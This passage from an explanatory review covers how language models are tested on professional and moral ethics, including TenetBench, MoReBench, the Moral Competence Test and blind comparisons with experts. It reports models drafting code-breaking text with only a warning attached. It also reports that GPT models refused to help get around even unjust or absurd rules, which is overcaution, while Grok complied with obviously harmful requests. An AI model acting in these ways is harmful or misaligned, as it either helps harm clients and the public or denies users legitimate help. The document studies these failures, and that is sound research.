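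The models gave a warning without refusing in 551 of their answers to improper requests, and in 400 of these they wrote the forbidden text anyway. In those 400 answers they flagged an ethical problem, which is roughly what exam questions test, but still did the wrong thing, as a lawyer would by drafting a misleading letter and attaching a note about its ethical problems.

Reasoning made this worse for some models. Twelve of the fourteen configurations ran with reasoning off, and the other two ran with it at the lowest setting. When the researchers turned it on for three models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's rate of avoiding conflicts fell from 64 to 42 percent and Qwen3.6-27B's fell from 71 to 53 percent, on about 70 requests each. The third model's smaller drop could be due to chance. Both Qwen models refused half as often with reasoning on. Of the 44 requests they no longer refused, 21 led to forbidden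 text with a warning and 19 to an acceptable answer. Reasoning models have tended to do best on professional exams, so a setting that might well raise a model's exam score can lower its compliance. Telling models to play the role of a professional also increased violations, by about four percentage points.

Compliance varied with the kind of duty. The models avoided breaking 61 percent of the clauses on confidential information but only 25 percent of those on conflicts of interest. Anichkov and colleagues suggest that general safety training already covers privacy, while duties specific to a profession get less attention. In LegalOn's test, GPT-4 scored 91 percent on conflicts of interest, one of its best subjects. The two studies used different models and codes, so the contrast proves nothing by itself, but it illustrates how a high mark on a subject could coexist with poor conduct in it.

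### How much weight TenetBench can bear

TenetBench measures whether a model helps users break their professional code, which is different from breaking one's own. The notary or auditor still decides whether to sign the document. One could argue that a drafting tool, like a word processor, should follow instructions and leave ethics to the professional. That argument is strongest when the user knows the rule and has a good reason for the request, and weak when the user relies on the model to produce acceptable work and doesn't know that the text breaks the code.

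The test also covers only part of professional ethics. Anichkov and colleagues read 745 clauses and judged that a text alone could break 155 of them, about one in five. Other clauses prohibit conduct that involves more than writing, such as embezzling or coming to work drunk, and many are too vague to break. The test also doesn't show how models behave when they can move money or send messages themselves.

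The judge may have found too many violations. It found that models broke the clause in 17 percent of their answers to the legitimate twins, and the human specialists flagged such answers about as often, so some of these requests were probably less legitimate than intended. The judge could also see notes on how each request threatened its clause, and removing them lowered the rate at which it found violations by six percentage points. Neither problem comes close to explaining the violation rate of 67 percent across all fourteen configurations. But Anichkov and colleagues accept that the ranking mostly reflects how readily models refuse, and they withdrew the broader claim that it measures conformity with professional codes.

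TRIDENT, a related test from 2026, links 2,652 harmful requests to clauses in three professional codes. It found that open models often hedge and then comply, and that specialising a model for a professional field doesn't by itself make it less likely to breach that field's code. This is some evidence that more professional knowledge doesn't necessarily improve conduct. PsychEthicsBench, also from 2026, is based on professional ethics in psychology. Its results are harder to interpret because it doesn't include matching legitimate requests and doesn't report checking its automatic judge against human judges.

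### Measuring knowledge and conduct in the same model

TenetBench can't show whether a model that broke a clause knew the rule and ignored it or had never learned it. To find out, researchers would have to test the same models' knowledge of the codes, which Anichkov and colleagues did not do. The closest overlap with an exam study is in finance. One of TenetBench's fifteen codes is for CFA charterholders and candidates, and Patel and colleagues tested models on CFA ethics questions, but the two studies did not test any of the same models.

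A study that combined the two would have an advantage over any study of people. People who fail the bar exam can't take clients, so researchers can't compare how they would treat clients with how those who pass do. With models, researchers can make that comparison by giving simulated clients to those that fail as well as those that pass.

A study comparing average scores across models would need many models. If exam scores and conduct correlated at 0.5, researchers would need about 29 models for an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation. At 0.32, the average correlation between situational judgement tests and later performance, they would need about 74. Models from the same developer tend to resemble one another, so the real numbers would be higher.

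Researchers could learn more from fewer models by running both tests on each clause of a code. They would ask the model an exam question about the clause and, in a separate conversation, ask it to write something that would break the clause. If the model gets the question wrong and writes the forbidden text, adding the code to its instructions may be enough. If it gets the question right and writes the text anyway, more knowledge won't help, and its developer would have to train the behaviour directly. A model that gets the question wrong but still refuses is probably relying on general caution, and may breach a duty that looks like routine paperwork.

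## Measuring ethical reasoning above entry level

The best models get almost the same scores on multiple-choice exams, so those scores are of little use for studying how exam performance relates to conduct. Harder questions would spread the scores out, but thoughtful people often disagree about hard cases in ethics, so examiners would have to accept more than one verdict and give marks for the reasoning. The marking scheme would also have to give extra credit to answers better than any the examiners could have written, because otherwise the test couldn't rank candidates who reason better than the examiners do.

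Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, mostly with general moral dilemmas rather than the rules of a profession.

### Open answers marked against a rubric

*MoReBench* (2025) is a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with its own scoring rubric. Some come from everyday life, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others, an AI system has to make the decision itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics, and a second expert reviewed each one.

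A rubric has at least 20 criteria, each with a weight between −3 and +3. Positive criteria describe what a good answer should do, such as listing the people affected, and negative criteria describe what it should avoid, such as recommending a crime. Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and an answer that does the reverse scores 0. If a rubric had only three criteria, worth +3, +2 and −3, an answer that met the first, missed the second and avoided the third would earn 6 of the 8 available points, for a score of 75.

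To check whether the rubrics favoured one verdict over another, the researchers asked experts to write careful answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, and other experts to argue just as carefully for the opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 53 and 55 percent, a difference chance could easily explain. The rubrics also distinguished the experts' good answers from ones they had deliberately written to be mediocre or poor. So it is possible to mark reasoning about a hard case without first deciding which verdict is right.

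The researchers marked the reasoning of 14 models, which met an average of 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48 percent of those about weighing considerations against one another. The scores were almost unrelated to the models' results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. The largest model in a family often did worse than a smaller one, perhaps because it wrote out less of its reasoning and so had fewer chances to meet a criterion.

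Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, attribute much of the models' poor performance to the rubrics. The rubric writers had instructions to write criteria that describe what most good answers would include, not one particular line of argument. By Zhu and Lazar's count, 44 percent of the 11,450 criteria they examined broke this rule. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the faulty criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes, then marked the models' final answers again. The table shows six of the 13 models.

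| Model | Score with original rubrics | Score with rewritten rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63% | 84% |
| Average of all 13 | 71% | 89% |

Zhu and Lazar consider this good news about the models, but it also makes them harder to rank. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6, and Gemma 3 4B, one of the two smallest, scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Either very small models reason about ethics nearly as well as the largest ones, or an answer can meet the more general criteria just by mentioning the right topics. The second explanation seems more likely to merit a check by human philosophers, because language models did the rewriting, reviewing and marking, and GPT-5.4 was also one of the models being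 marked.

The models' scores are also hard to compare with people's. The experts' careful answers scored 53 to 55 percent under the original rubrics, lower than any model's final answers. But the experts covered only 30 cases and kept to about 500 words, and longer answers tend to meet more criteria.

A rubric is also limited to the points its writer thought of. Zhu and Lazar had 11 models write their own rubrics and compared these with the philosophers' on 100 cases. They counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. Many of the models' extra points concerned presentation, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, but 397 concerned duties, rights or autonomy. An answer that raised one of those 397 points would have received no credit for it under the philosopher's rubric, however relevant the point was.

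### The Moral Competence Test

The Moral Competence Test, by the German psychologist Georg Lind, needs no expert verdicts. It draws on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops through six stages, from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The test has two dilemmas, one about a doctor and euthanasia and the other about workers who break the law in a dispute with their company. For each dilemma, the person rates six arguments in favour of the action and six against it, one from each stage, on a scale from −4 to +4. The score, called the C-index, is:

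C = 100 × (variation in ratings between stages ÷ total variation in ratings)

Total variation is the sum of the squared differences between the 24 ratings and their average. The variation between stages is the same sum with each rating replaced by the average for its stage. Someone who rates arguments purely by their stage scores 100, while someone who gives +4 to every argument on their own side and −4 to every opposing argument scores 0, because their ratings for each stage average zero. The test therefore measures whether people can recognise a good argument for a conclusion they reject.

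Rashid, Skelly and colleagues gave the test to two versions of ChatGPT 50 times each in 2023 and reported the results in *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* (2024). GPT-3.5 averaged 19.3 and GPT-4 averaged 29.0. Both averages are in the medium band, which usually runs from 10 to 29, while scores above 30 are high. Rashid and colleagues describe these results as comparable to those of doctors in training.

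GPT-4's scores had a standard deviation of 11 points. If they followed a bell curve, nearly half its attempts would have counted as high and about one in 25 as low, so a single attempt is weak evidence about the model. Its average ratings show that favoring one side of a dilemma kept its score down. On the workers' dilemma, GPT-4 rated arguments against the workers about 2.2 points higher than arguments for them. The side an argument supported accounted for about 63 percent of the variation in those averages, and the argument's stage accounted for about 31 percent.

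A higher C-index doesn't always mean better reasoning, because the formula ignores which stages a person prefers. Someone who consistently favoured arguments about avoiding punishment over those about universal principles would also score 100. So would someone who gave every argument from the same stage the same rating, even if one fitted the case and another didn't. Someone who rated those two arguments differently would lose points. Rashid and colleagues add that the test was designed to compare groups, that critics have challenged Kohlberg's theory, and that the dilemmas may have been in ChatGPT's training data.

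### Blind comparison with an expert

Researchers can also show people two answers without saying who wrote them and ask which is better. This kind of comparison has no maximum score, because raters can still prefer one system over another however good both are.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and no less nuanced.

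The raters may have been responding to the writing. An earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had asked American adults to compare GPT-4's moral explanations with those of undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's apparent advantage to its style. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* tried to remove this advantage by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. It also used a panel of ethics experts, which included four pastors, according to Knowledge at Wharton. These precautions are sensible, but expert raters can still overlook a reply's merits.

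Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found a sign that raters miss some of those merits. They collected analyses of moral cases from six language models, members of the public and, in a second experiment, professional philosophers. In each experiment, nearly 600 members of the public compared pairs of analyses on five points, such as how well each identified the facts that mattered. The researchers then estimated a strength, β, for each source, using the Bradley–Terry model:

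P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

The Rasch model uses the same curve, with a question in place of the opponent. Members of the public had a β of 0. In the first experiment, GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 for identifying the relevant facts, so raters would prefer its analysis to a member of the public's about 58 percent of the time.

The philosophers did not do significantly better than the public on any of the five points. Kilov and colleagues had picked the best of several public responses to each case, which set a high standard. It is also possible that training in moral philosophy doesn't help people analyse everyday cases, or that it does and the raters couldn't tell. If the raters did overlook the philosophers' expertise, they would probably overlook a model's too, and the comparison would rank models by how good their answers seem to a layperson.

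### Responding to what matters in a case

Kilov and colleagues used published cases in their first experiment, and no model did significantly worse than the public. Their second experiment used new cases that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant facts. Raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's analysis to a member of the public's only about 41 percent of the time. An exam writer who reduces a messy situation to a paragraph has already done much of the sorting of relevant from irrelevant facts for the candidate.

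Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues published a roadmap for testing this ability in *Nature* in 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), from the university of co-author Joshua May, explains that the roadmap distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A system performs well if it gives acceptable answers, but it is competent only if it gives them for the reasons that make them acceptable.

To tell the two apart, the roadmap recommends changing the details of new cases, much as researchers did with the blood transfusion case. For example, a lie to one's spouse usually becomes acceptable if it keeps a surprise party secret, but not if it is told on Tuesday instead of Monday. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even an irrelevant change of labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", affected models' moral judgments. May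 does not think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

Newer results on irrelevant details are more favourable to the models. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added irrelevant details, an emotional story or an unrelated chat, and asked again. The models often listed a different number of features, but the meaning of the lists stayed much the same. The researchers measured this by computing the similarity between the two lists, which required no answer key or judge.

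The method can't detect when a model always overlooks a feature, because the model's two lists will still match. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models find the right features in the simple versions. All eight models passed, so the test also doesn't rank them. Seth Lazar, who worked on this study and on the reply to *MoReBench*, acknowledges in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the test may not be sensitive enough to separate good models, although a very small model failed it.

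Lazar also describes a test in which changing the case should change the answer. Users asked models to help them get around a rule. In some cases the rule was unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no authority to do so, and in others a refusal would have been justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all cases. xAI's Grok rarely refused, even when the request was obviously harmful. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the cases apart. The test separates models that would all pass an exam on the rules, where always siding with the rule would look diligent. But Lazar's group had to decide which rules deserved to be followed, so a model with a better understanding of authority than theirs would lose marks.

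### An examinee better than the examiners

Around 1960, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, but within two decades most preferred to tell them. If examiners in 1960 had based an answer key on the opinions of experienced doctors, a candidate who chose to tell the patient the truth would have lost the mark.

Suppose an exam has 100 questions, and the experts' agreed answer is mistaken on four of them. The table compares three candidates.

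| Candidate | Matches the key on the 96 sound questions | Matches the key on the 4 mistaken ones | Score | Answers that are really right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoner | 96 | 0 | 96% | 100% |
| Weaker reasoner who shares the experts' mistakes | 92 | 4 | 96% | 92% |
| Exact copy of the experts | 96 | 4 | 100% | 96% |

The perfect reasoner gets the same score as a candidate who gets eight questions wrong, and a lower score than one who merely reproduces the experts' opinions. Language models learn from what people have written, so they could realistically gain marks by sharing the experts' mistakes.

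MedEthEx, an early medical ethics program, had this limit by design. As *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains, it was trained on one medical ethicist's verdicts to predict what she would advise in new cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it would have matched her judgment, even where other ethicists thought she was wrong.

Some philosophers would object to the example because it assumes that every question has a right answer. Lazar's group instead asks whether an answer is reasonable, meaning well argued and within a range that society can accept. This standard protects a candidate who disagrees with the experts on an open question. It also makes ranking harder, because two reasonable answers count equally even if one is wiser. An answer ahead of its time may fall outside the range.

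### Partial remedies

Examiners could review every question on which a strong candidate disagrees with the key. In the example, the first two candidates each disagree with it on four questions, so the experts would have only eight to reconsider. But reviewers are likely to share the blind spots of the people who wrote the key, so they may miss some of its mistakes. Suppose the experts correct two of their four mistakes and leave the sound answers alone. The perfect reasoner's score rises to 98 percent and the weaker reasoner's falls to 94, but the copy of the experts also scores 98 because it still gets credit for repeating the other two mistakes.

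The experts could also read the candidate's argument before deciding on the mark. People can often follow a good argument that they wouldn't have thought of, as a student can check a proof she couldn't have written. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites a similar proposal by Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert to judge a system by whether its justification survives critical scrutiny. But a moral argument can't be checked line by line as a proof can, and Lazar notes that current models can easily produce a justification for any side of a problem. Examiners could guard against this by also having the model defend the opposite answer. If the experts find both arguments equally convincing, their agreement with the first is weak evidence that it is right.

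Testing whether a system's answers to related cases are consistent depends less on the examiners' opinions. Lazar's group did this with 100 "ladders" of seven statements, in which each step made an option more worth choosing. A ladder might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. The researchers repeatedly asked models to choose between each step and an unrelated alternative. A model with coherent values should choose the option more often as it improves. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent for coherence, while a base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, scored 10 percent. The models ranked the steps of a ladder in the expected order about 97 percent of the time, but their choices didn't always follow that ranking.

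The best models still fall short of the top score on this test, whereas they nearly reach it on the rewritten rubrics. The test's ladders work because everyone agrees that saving more lives is better. People disagree about how much each consideration should count when a lawyer decides whether to reveal a client's secret, so examiners who linked such cases would have to settle part of the dispute themselves. A system can also be consistent but wrong, as a lawyer would be if she always put her clients' secrets ahead of other people's lives.
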